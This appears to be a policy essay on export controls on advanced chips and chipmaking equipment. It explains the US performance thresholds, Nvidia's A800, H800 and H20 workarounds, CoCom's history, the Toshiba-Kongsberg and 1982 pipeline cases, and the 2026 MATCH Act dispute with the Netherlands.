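MAC_TOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its peak, and b is the bit length of the numbers it processes. Each step contains two operations, hence the 2. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by b gives a chip that works on 16-bit numbers the same TPP as one that works on 8-bit numbers at twice the speed. If a chip handles several lengths, its highest TPP is the one that counts.

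Nvidia's A100 performs 156 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, and it transfers data at exactly 600 GB/s, so the rule covered it. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same TPP but a transfer rate of 400 GB/s. It modified the more powerful H100 in much the same way to make the H800. Nvidia could legally export both modified chips without a licence.

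In October 2023 the United States dropped the data-transfer condition and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It now required a licence for any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covered chips with a density below 5.92 if they had either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

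Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 148 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368, which is 1.3 percent below the lower tier. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, under the limit of 3.2. The table applies the rules to Nvidia's specifications for all five chips.

| Chip | TPP | Data transfer (GB/s) | Performance density | Covered in October 2022? | Covered in October 2023? |
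|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Neither rule limited memory. Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, so it runs trained models better than expected from its TPP. Chinese companies could also buy high-bandwidth memory separately until a December 2024 rule restricted stacks that deliver more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. That rule did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, as in the H20. It also added software tools and 24 types of chipmaking equipment to the list.

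### How small a yard?

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the aim as a "high fence" around a "small yard", with strict controls on a few critical technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. Narrow controls are easier to run because each added item brings more applications for officials to read. Allied companies also lose fewer sales, which lowers π in the supplier model and weakens the temptation to defect. Lind and Mastanduno judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, after its members had settled on a narrow embargo. As the Cold War ended, many of the European officials who met a delegation from the National Academies still favoured this approach and wanted to shorten the list while keeping some controls on very advanced technology.

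Advocates of wider controls reply that companies can see exactly how to avoid narrow ones. A chip designer can work out from a published limit how much performance to remove, and a Chinese factory can check a published list of machines to see which ones it can still buy. American officials then widen the rules to close the gap, as they did in 2023 and 2024. On this view, the controls expanded because they had started out so narrow.

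The chips support only part of that reply. The A800 had two-thirds of the A100's data-transfer speed and the same computing power, so Nvidia avoided the 2022 rule with little loss of performance. Engineers could also work around the slower connections. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s and adapted its training software to them. Avoiding the 2023 rule required a much larger cut in performance, since the H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). The first rule's main fault was that it covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering whichever mattered less. A rule can stay narrow and still work if a chip that falls below its limits is much less useful to the buyer.

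### Fixed limits on a moving frontier

Even a well-chosen limit becomes outdated as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate from data through 2025 that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, or grown about elevenfold in five years. CoCom reviewed its lists every three or four years. At this rate of growth, performance would double at least twice between reviews.

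For a denial coalition, a fixed limit on chips becomes stricter as the frontier advances. Nvidia's B300, the most powerful chip in the study, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. The gap shrank to 3.54 times when the United States agreed in December 2025 to let approved customers abroad buy the H200. Both gaps hold only if the controls work and no supplier beyond their reach sells an equivalent. But a limit that nobody updates eventually covers ordinary products, as happened with personal computers. At the same rate of progress, a modest chip with a TPP of 600 would have successors above 4,800 in a little over four years, and the coalition would then be restricting them.

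A fixed compute limit on training runs becomes harder to enforce as hardware improves. A developer using H100s at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed would need about 32,500 chips to reach a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days. If hardware keeps improving at the same rate, about 2,900 chips would be enough in five years. Many more organisations could then exceed the threshold, and inspectors would have to find smaller sites.

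Better training methods also let developers build equally capable systems with less compute, and so stay below the threshold. If, for illustration, the compute needed halved every year, a system that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in five years. With the better hardware, roughly 90 chips could train it in 90 days. The threshold would still bind the largest developers, but others could stay below it and build systems with the abilities it was meant to control.

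Governments that set a FLOP or chip limit therefore need to agree at the outset on how they will change it. If changes require unanimity, the old limit stays in force whenever they disagree, and any government that benefits from it can block a new one, as Russia has done with updates to Wassenaar's lists. The governments could instead give the limit an expiry date. Those that wanted a limit would then be under pressure to negotiate a new one, but a government that wanted none could let the limit lapse by refusing to agree.

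## Why some allies held back and others sold

CoCom's members could agree on a list, but only national governments could stop companies from selling what was on it. The committee could not penalise a member that failed to enforce the list, and Wrubel notes in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989) that each government decided for itself whether to bring a sale to the committee at all. Members that feared the Soviet Union complied more readily than those that depended on trade with it. Washington could also offer rewards or threaten penalties. But a government had little reason to hold its own companies back if it thought other countries' companies were selling.

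### Fear and aid in the early 1950s

By the spring of 1950, a few months after CoCom began work, officials in the US Commerce and Defense Departments were frustrated enough with the allies to suggest coercing them if high-level talks failed. The State Department opposed coercion and got its way, according to *Trade as a strategic weapon*. The Korean War, which began that June, did more to change European minds. Governments that had thought a Soviet attack unlikely began to prepare for one and accepted a much longer CoCom list of controlled goods.

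The alarm faded after the Korean armistice of 1953. Britain pressed for a much shorter list, and in August 1954 the members cut their three grades of control from 474 items to 252. The United States, which had controlled another 113 items alone, shortened its national list to roughly match. American officials had worried that keeping a longer list might force them to apply controls against Western Europe. In tacit exchange, the allies agreed to enforce the shorter lists better.

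Western Europe also needed the trade. American officials estimated that during the Marshall Plan, the US aid programme for European recovery, Western Europe would have to import $5 billion to $6 billion of goods from Eastern Europe and export about as much in return. A total embargo would have undermined the recovery that American taxpayers were funding.

Congress tried to use American aid as leverage. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act after Representative Laurie Battle, denied aid to any country that let strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc, but an exception clause allowed the president to continue it. Three senators had proposed a version without that discretion, but Senator John Sparkman helped persuade the Senate to back Battle's bill.

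The administration used the exception clause and seldom, if ever, cut a country's aid. It had handled an earlier law the same way in 1951, when officials drew up a list of countries to exempt and a justification for each. The threat to cut aid was weak because the aid went to allies whose economies and armies the United States wanted to strengthen against the Soviet Union. The Act may still have helped American diplomats, who could tell their counterparts that Congress was losing patience.

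### Britain ends the stricter embargo on China

During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a sister committee, ChinCom, to control exports to China. Its list was longer than the one for the Soviet Union, and officials called the gap the "China differential". Once the fighting stopped, the gap became hard to defend because the Soviet Union could legally buy the extra items in Western Europe and pass them on to China. The differential mainly added cost and delay. Britain, which governed Hong Kong and had traded with China for generations, wanted to sell directly.

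In May 1957, after the members failed to agree on a compromise, Britain announced that it would apply the same controls to China as to the Soviet bloc. Other members soon followed. The United States kept its own almost complete ban on trade with China until 1971 but did not punish Britain.

Britain's open defection alone was enough to end the stricter embargo on China, because members that kept to it would have lost orders to British firms without stopping China from getting the goods. CoCom itself survived. Britain had dropped only the extra restrictions and still applied the Soviet list to China.

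### Suspicion between competitors

In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Wrubel recounts that the US government first refused because the presses could help Soviet aircraft makers. It then reversed itself because the Soviets could get equivalent presses from France, where their export was not being controlled, a justification known as foreign availability. But when Washington asked CoCom for an exception, the committee refused because France had never admitted to supplying comparable machines, and Cyril Bath lost the sale. Investigators found that French firms had exported such machines without seeking CoCom's approval.

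Washington usually overlooked its allies' evasions because it feared that pressing them would break up CoCom. This kept the committee together, but it gave companies that obeyed the rules good reason to suspect that their competitors were cheating.

The French sales that changed Toshiba's mind also broke CoCom's rules. Lind and Mastanduno report that the French government defended them by arguing that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits and that the committee "did not work very well".

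### What Toshiba and Kongsberg sold

Around 1980 the Soviet Union learned from a spy ring led by John Walker, who had served in the US Navy, that the Americans were tracking its submarines by the noise of their propellers. Quieter propellers needed more precisely shaped blades, and the machines to cut them were made in the West and Japan. Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB, sought these machines through Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow.

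In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, agreed to sell four milling machines for $17.4 million. According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (King's College London, 2014), each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet (9 metres) across. The machines could cut along nine axes at once, while CoCom barred sales of machines with three or more. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that guided them.

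Both companies lied to get their licences. Toshiba Machine said it was exporting a two-axis model to an electric power utility in Leningrad. Nobody at Japan's trade ministry questioned the application, although the model did not appear in the company's sales brochures. The ministry alone handled export licensing, so no other department checked its work. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its computers were for less advanced machines. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviet Union four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, for $10.7 million.

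Accounts differ on how the allies found out about the sale. Japanese officials said Wako Koeki's Moscow manager wrote to CoCom in 1985 after failing to extort money for his silence. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. The public learned of the sale in April 1987 from a Detroit newspaper.

### How much damage did the sale do?

One Pentagon official estimated that the machines had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over the next two decades to make up for it. Senator Jesse Helms told Congress that the distance at which NATO could hear Soviet submarines had fallen from 200 miles to 10. The Japanese government disputed the American view of the damage. The damage was so uncertain that King's College London found claims ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion.

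The timing partly supports the doubters. The Soviet navy's Victor III submarines, in service since the late 1970s, were already much quieter than earlier ones. Only two of the nine-axis machines were in place by December 1983. American officials later believed that those machines made propellers for aircraft carriers, and that the submarine propellers were made by the five-axis machines, which were not all running until late 1984. If so, the sales cannot explain any improvement before then.

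Toshiba's refusing to sell would have prevented less harm if the machines France sold could have done the same work. But France described its machines as only slightly over the limit, which suggests they were less capable. Even the lowest estimate of the damage is about 35 times what Toshiba Machine charged for all eight machines.

### Penalties at home and in Washington

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company over $100 million in sales, or 12 percent of its exports. The chairman and president of its parent, Toshiba Corporation, resigned. Japan also raised the maximum prison sentence for breaking CoCom's rules from three years to five and planned to increase its licensing inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information.

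The staffing figures show that allies were also free riding on enforcement. Norway had six officials overseeing export licences, while the US licensing office had 488. A small country needs fewer officials, but six had little chance of spotting a false description of a complex machine.

Many in Congress wanted harsher punishment. Bown notes that the scandal came during a bitter trade rivalry in which Japanese companies, including Toshiba, were often beating American ones. One member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public, and others called for a ban on all the company's products. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions. An official paper in the CIA's files argues that working with Japan and Norway to strengthen their controls would achieve more than trade penalties.

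Congress imposed penalties anyway in the 1988 trade act. For three years it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, and it barred federal agencies from buying from their parent companies, with exceptions for military needs. The act named no French company.

Almost three years after the scandal, the National Academies judged that Japan was enforcing its controls far more rigorously than ever. Japan had made most of its reforms before the American penalties took effect, though the threat of a wider ban probably encouraged the reforms. That threat was more believable than the Battle Act's because Congress could hurt one company's sales without weakening an ally's defences.

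### The 2023 agreement on chipmaking machines

In 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block ASML from selling its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, and the block remains in place. But when the United States restricted exports of its own chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, Chinese factories could still buy ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines and many Japanese tools. One American official conceded that the new controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

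The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly struck a deal early in 2023. *Choking on Export Controls?* (Kilcrease 2025) calls it a political success and credits persistent diplomacy, detailed technical consultations and the goodwill the Biden administration had built by working with Europe and Japan on sanctions against Russia. But a former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed only "under significant duress". Goodwill may explain Japan's decision better than the Dutch one, since Japan has a territorial dispute with China and was already moving closer to Washington.

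Japan and the Netherlands announced plans for export controls in March 2023, five months after the American rules. Japan's controls, on 23 types of equipment, took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* cites Chinese customs data showing that China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment, most of it from the Netherlands and Japan, in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. China was also building factories for older kinds of chips, so stockpiling ahead of the controls may not account for the whole increase.

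CoCom avoided this problem because its decisions applied to all members at the same time. A buyer might learn that a control was coming, but it could not spend months buying from a member that had not yet adopted it.

The Dutch and Japanese controls were also weaker than the American ones. The United States normally refuses licences for controlled chips going to China, whereas Japan did not adopt a presumption of refusal for its equipment. Washington also forbade Americans to help make advanced chips in China, even with equipment that needed no licence, while Dutch and Japanese engineers faced no such ban under the deal.

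### What allied laws permit

Allied governments often lack legal powers that the United States has, but they had enough to carry out the 2023 deal. The European Union cannot require its members to control chipmaking equipment, but Article 9 of its export-control regulation lets each member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security. The Dutch government used that power. Japan relied on its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, the law it had used to prosecute Toshiba Machine's employees.

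The table compares American powers with those that CSIS found in the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in March 2025.

| Type of control | United States | Allies and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Items that no multilateral regime lists | Yes | Yes, though in the EU only member states can impose them |
| Named foreign companies | Yes, on broad security and foreign-policy grounds | None in the EU; narrower powers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
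| Unlisted goods for a particular use | Weapons programmes, and advanced chip production in China | Mostly weapons programmes and some military uses |
| Help from citizens and companies | Weapons programmes, interpreted to include advanced chips in China | Weapons programmes only, under export-control law |
| Foreign-made goods | Yes, through the foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent |

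The last row matters because companies can move production. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, where the Japanese rules did not apply.

Some governments have used other means to limit China's access to technology. South Korea has used a law on industrial secrets to stop companies from transferring technology to China, and Taiwan restricts its citizens' work for Chinese chipmakers. In June 2025 Taiwan also added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers. CSIS concludes that the allies' willingness to act and capacity to enforce, as well as their missing legal powers, help explain why they lag behind the United States.

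### More to lose from refusing China

CoCom's members had much less to lose than today's allies. Their trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, never exceeded 10 percent of their overall trade, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. Wrubel puts the share at 2 to 6 percent for the larger European countries in the early 1980s, and at 1.7 percent of exports for the United States. Even at that level, the allies quarreled badly in 1982 over a Soviet gas pipeline. Today, China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

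Total trade is only a rough guide to the cost of an embargo, because the seller loses only its sales of listed goods. Total trade matters mainly because China can retaliate against unrelated industries. The direct cost is easier to see in a single company. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, June 2026) reported that the less advanced machines targeted by the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, made up about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue for the year. Japan's one-year ban cost Toshiba Machine 12 percent of its exports, and a Japanese official described the sanctions as the toughest possible short of bankrupting the company. Full compliance could now cost ASML a larger share of its business than Toshiba Machine lost as punishment.

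The threat is also less immediate for many suppliers than it was during the Cold War. The Soviet army stood on the border of West Germany, while China poses no direct military threat to Germany or the Netherlands. South Korea and Taiwan are much closer to China, but both worry about provoking it, as Norway and Denmark once worried about provoking Moscow.

The Biden administration dealt with some of these costs by granting waivers to Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which all have factories in China that depend on American equipment. SK Hynix's chairman had said of losing the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover." The waivers let the companies keep supplying those factories with restricted technology below the most advanced level.

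Lind and Mastanduno see the waivers as a choice to protect the coalition even though this weakened the embargo. The waivers weakened it less than letting Chinese chipmakers buy the same tools would have, because the three companies kept control of their factories. But the factories still trained Chinese workers and supplied Chinese customers. In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the standing waivers and then issued annual licences for 2026, which let Washington change the terms each year.

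### Would a new CoCom help?

In 2022, Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the US Commerce Department, and Emily Weinstein, a technology-policy researcher, proposed a successor to CoCom called "CoCom's daughter". Its members would be "techno-democracies" aligned with the United States, and its targets would include Russia and China. Vaughan and Feng (2022), in *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse*, set out the two main arguments for such a body. First, when a country acts alone, its companies lose sales to foreign competitors and the target still gets the goods. Second, the existing regimes are a poor substitute because most deal only with weapons of mass destruction and Russia can block decisions at Wassenaar. Wolf and Weinstein also pointed to the allies' joint response to the invasion of Ukraine as evidence that governments could agree on more.

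Lind and Mastanduno reply that a formal body would force its members to choose between the United States and China, or at least appear to. Several European governments balked at such a choice even in 1949, when the Soviet threat was greater and much less trade was at stake. South Korea might refuse to join, and Washington might then feel compelled to punish it. They also expect the United States to use a permanent organisation to pursue other aims, such as human rights and secure supply chains, which would make agreement harder as the list grew. Wolf and Weinstein did want the new body to cover both of these aims.

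The coalition against Russia supports the proposal less strongly than it first appears to. European governments saw the invasion of Ukraine as a direct threat to their own security, and no comparable event has persuaded them to treat China the same way. But Lind and Mastanduno's own evidence also counts against relying on separate deals, since they blame the lack of a common institution for the delay that let Chinese firms stockpile. Governments could avoid such delays without founding an organisation. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States could have agreed on a starting date before any of them announced controls, although this would have left American exports uncontrolled until the slowest partner was ready.

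### Pax Silica as a looser alternative

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI and reduce reliance on China. Members sign a short declaration of shared aims and then negotiate individual projects with Washington. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports that the initiative had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan by mid-2026. Bean supports it but acknowledges complaints that it is non-binding and unfocused, and finds few tangible results so far. One pilot project would track shipments of AI hardware through Panama, which could eventually help officials enforce export controls.

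The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign until 23 June 2026, the same day as the European Commission. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had travelled to Washington mainly to lobby against the MATCH Act. His government hoped that joining would show it was a reliable partner and help convince Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough. The Netherlands could therefore join while still opposing further controls, and joining may even have been a way to oppose them.

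In November 2026 the United States asked for somewhat more. It and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and to enforce their own national policies more strongly. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the signatories proposed five working groups but accepted no immediate trade restrictions.

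The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign the declaration, so it lacks the governments that license ASML's and TSMC's exports. They may not have been ready, or Washington may not have asked them. The signing took place at a "founders retreat", which may have limited who was invited, but India signed even though it joined Pax Silica after its launch.

Loose coordination has not spared governments from choosing sides, either. In August 2026 the State Department prepared a letter to 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI in June. *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, reports that Washington planned to tell them to pick either its AI coalition or Beijing's. Lind and Mastanduno had expected a formal body to force that choice, but the United States was ready to demand it without one.

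## Using American law to bind allies

The United States negotiated allied controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, but they came late and were weaker than its own. It can also apply American law directly to an allied company without the consent of that company's government. Applying one state's export law to foreign firms and foreign-made goods is called extraterritorial control.

### How the law follows the goods

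American licence requirements also cover re-exports, such as a German company's sale of an American laser to China. The harder cases are goods that a foreign company makes itself.

One test, the minimum-content or "de minimis" rule, applies US law to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25 percent but 10 percent for exports to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. Parts count only if they would need a licence for the destination. Suppose a Dutch machine sells for €40 million and contains €6 million of parts that are controlled for both China and Iran. The share is 15 percent, so its maker could sell it to China without a US licence, but would need one to sell it to Iran. For some chipmaking equipment, the United States has cut the threshold to zero.

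The foreign direct product rule is based on how a product was made, so it can cover a Taiwanese chip with no American parts. For example, an American company might use controlled US technology to build an etching machine, which a factory in Taiwan then uses to make chips. Each chip is the direct product of a plant whose major equipment is itself the direct product of American technology, so the United States claims the right to license its export. The rule can also cover a chip because it was designed with American software. Most versions of the rule apply only to particular buyers, destinations or uses, because otherwise the United States would have to license much of the world's electronics.

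The rule dates from 1959 but became a major tool only in 2020, when the Commerce Department rewrote it to cover chips made for Huawei. Huawei could still design advanced chips, but TSMC, which had made its best ones, stopped accepting its orders that May and ended shipments in September.

A foreign company obeys American export controls mainly because it needs American suppliers. The law allows civil fines of about $300,000 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is higher, and criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. These penalties are hard to enforce against a firm with no staff or assets in the United States. A denial order is harder to ignore, because it forbids anyone to provide the firm with American goods, software or technology. In April 2018 the Commerce Department imposed one on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had sold American equipment to Iran and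 then misled investigators. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. It paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow to have the order lifted.

The United States has so far avoided using these powers fully against its closest partners. In December 2024 it applied the foreign direct product rule to many foreign-made chipmaking machines but exempted exports from about thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan.

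### The pipeline dispute of 1982

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a gas pipeline of about 4,500 km from Urengoy in Siberia to its western border, where it would connect with lines to Western Europe. European banks lent much of the money on subsidised terms, and European companies supplied pipes, turbines and compressors. The Reagan administration feared that gas sales would earn Moscow hard currency and make Western Europe dependent on Soviet supplies. European governments wanted the fuel after two oil shocks and the orders during a recession.

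The turbines that would pump the gas were a General Electric design. GE made the rotors, and John Brown in Scotland, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy built turbines around them. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, including GE's rotors. But the December ban did not cover Alsthom-Atlantique, a French company that GE had licensed to make the same rotors.

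On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms using American licences, even for contracts they had already signed. Less than two weeks earlier, European leaders had left a summit at Versailles believing they had a compromise on Soviet trade credits. They also noticed that Reagan was blocking sales by European engineering firms after ending the American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981.

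European governments told their firms to deliver. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act to forbid four companies, including John Brown, to obey the American order. France requisitioned Dresser-France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, and three of its compressors shipped from Le Havre on 26 August. Italy and West Germany also backed their companies' contracts, and the European Community protested that the American measures broke international law. In September a court in The Hague rejected the American ban as an excuse and ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of a Houston company, to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union.

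Washington responded with denial orders. The first orders cut off Dresser-France and the French contractor Creusot-Loire from all American goods and technology, but officials soon narrowed them to oil and gas equipment. It then issued orders against the British, Italian and West German turbine makers. The companies had to break either American law or their own governments' instructions, and they delivered the equipment despite the American orders.

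George Shultz, who became secretary of state that July, negotiated a way out. On 13 November Reagan lifted the sanctions and announced that the allies would sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied alternatives, would strengthen CoCom's controls and would coordinate their export credits. France denied the same day that it was party to any such agreement.

The Europeans kept their contracts, and Soviet gas reached France through the new line in early 1984. Washington got studies and a renewed effort in CoCom, though the allies had been discussing credits before the June order and might have conceded as much without it. American companies lost business. Caterpillar lost orders for pipelaying machines to its Japanese competitor Komatsu. In 1985 Congress restricted the president's power to break existing export contracts for foreign policy reasons.

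### Designing American parts out

A foreign company can also respond by no longer buying American parts. The best-known case is satellites. After American satellite makers helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches, Congress reacted in 1998 by having commercial satellites treated as munitions. The munitions rules had no minimum-content test, so one controlled American component put a whole European satellite under US law. Alcatel Space, later Thales Alenia Space, developed a satellite that it advertised as free of such components. Its customers could then use inexpensive Chinese rockets, for which Washington was refusing licences.

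The American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. American manufacturers blamed the new rules, but there are other explanations. The American share was unusually high in 1998 because American companies were building most of the satellites for two large phone networks, Iridium and Globalstar. Both networks went bankrupt within a few years, and the telecoms crash of 2001 cut commercial orders. European manufacturers had also merged into larger firms with government support, and a weak euro made their satellites cheaper around 2000.

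Alcatel's special satellites can explain little of the fall in the American share, since they began to reach orbit only in the middle of the decade. Licensing delays may have driven other customers away from American firms before then. The rules probably reduced the American share, but by less than 22 percentage points.

The satellites also turned out to contain controlled American parts. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million for violations that included selling parts it had wrongly classified as uncontrolled. Thales Alenia abandoned the product line. It had a strong commercial reason to design out the controlled parts and about a decade to do it, but had not fully succeeded. The incentive may now extend to AI services, since the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

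### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would end Washington's restraint towards Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. American officials would list the chipmaking equipment that China cannot yet make at comparable quality, and the Chinese factories that produce advanced chips. They would then ask allied governments to match American controls on both by a deadline. If an ally missed it, the United States would impose the controls directly on that ally's companies.

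The first U.S. House text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) covers every deep-ultraviolet immersion machine, which prints chip patterns through a thin layer of water. It also covers servicing, including remote software updates and training. It exempts factories in China that foreign companies already own, such as Samsung's. The bill would control foreign-made equipment under the direct product rule or if it contained any controlled American content. It would also control any machine containing chips that were presumably designed or made with American technology. Almost all modern machines contain such chips, so a toolmaker could not escape the controls by replacing its American parts.

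Congress has several versions of the bill. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) keeps the 150-day deadline but describes a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" for allies as the best path. Michael Baumgartner, the Republican who introduced the House bill, later offered two milder texts: the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) and its *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which was meant for the annual defence bill.

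| | First House text, April | Senate text, April | Baumgartner's later texts, April and June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days for allies to match US controls | 150 | 150 | 240 |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences for listed equipment | Refused | Refused | Normally refused |
| Servicing at listed factories | Refused | Refused | Licence required |
| American content that triggers control | Any controlled content | Any content | Any controlled content |

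With the extension, an ally would have up to 240 days under the April bills and 300 under Baumgartner's later texts. The later texts also require officials to warn the chief executives of allied toolmakers in writing about the penalties for violations. All versions would let Washington lift its controls once the ally had adopted equivalent ones, and would require it to restore them if the ally later weakened its own.

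The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). In July it was included with two other chip measures in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, according to a news report published by Senator Banks's office (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But by 8 December the bill's prospects were less certain. The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thought it was too broad and needed amending, and IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Congress might not take it up until the following year.

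### Sponsors and opponents

Pete Ricketts, the Republican who introduced the Senate bill, complains in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their allied competitors, and that controls on named companies are easy to evade through front companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that lawmakers also hope to stop Chinese chipmakers from buying machines for an older factory and later moving them to a more advanced one.

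The Netherlands has led the public opposition to the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November, "We will not simply be told what to do." He said he would ask the American administration not to enforce the bill if it passed (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, Reuters). He also warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). In early December he cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*).

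At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch. Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that Europe's existing controls had "no leakage". *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relayed both remarks from Politico. Šefčovič's point about leakage, even if correct, does not answer the bill's sponsors, who mainly object to sales that European law allows.

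ASML could lose sales in China, which provided 29.1 percent of its total in 2025, or €9.52 billion, and which the company expects to provide about 20 percent in 2026, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Those figures include what Chinese customers pay for servicing and upgrades, a business that earned ASML €8.19 billion worldwide in 2025. In 2024, Peter Wennink, who had recently retired as ASML's chief executive, complained that the American restrictions were driven more by ideology than by facts. Japan has a similar stake because, as IO+ points out, the bill could also affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. The public campaign, however, has been mostly European.

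Beijing called the chip measures in the defence bill a threat to global supply chains, according to a July report by Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The dispute has also given Beijing an opportunity to engage the Dutch government. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was working to stop the bill. According to Chen, he and his Chinese counterpart then issued a declaration reaffirming the importance of talks between their countries on export controls.

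### A stronger hold than in 1982

Washington could not stop the pipeline partly because the equipment it wanted to block was already in Europe or could be made there. France could requisition finished compressors, and Alsthom could make GE's rotors. By contrast, ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines use light sources from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML owns. The United States can stop Cymer's exports with ordinary export law, and the Dutch government cannot requisition a factory in California. The MATCH texts let officials use this leverage by restricting essential components instead of the finished machine.

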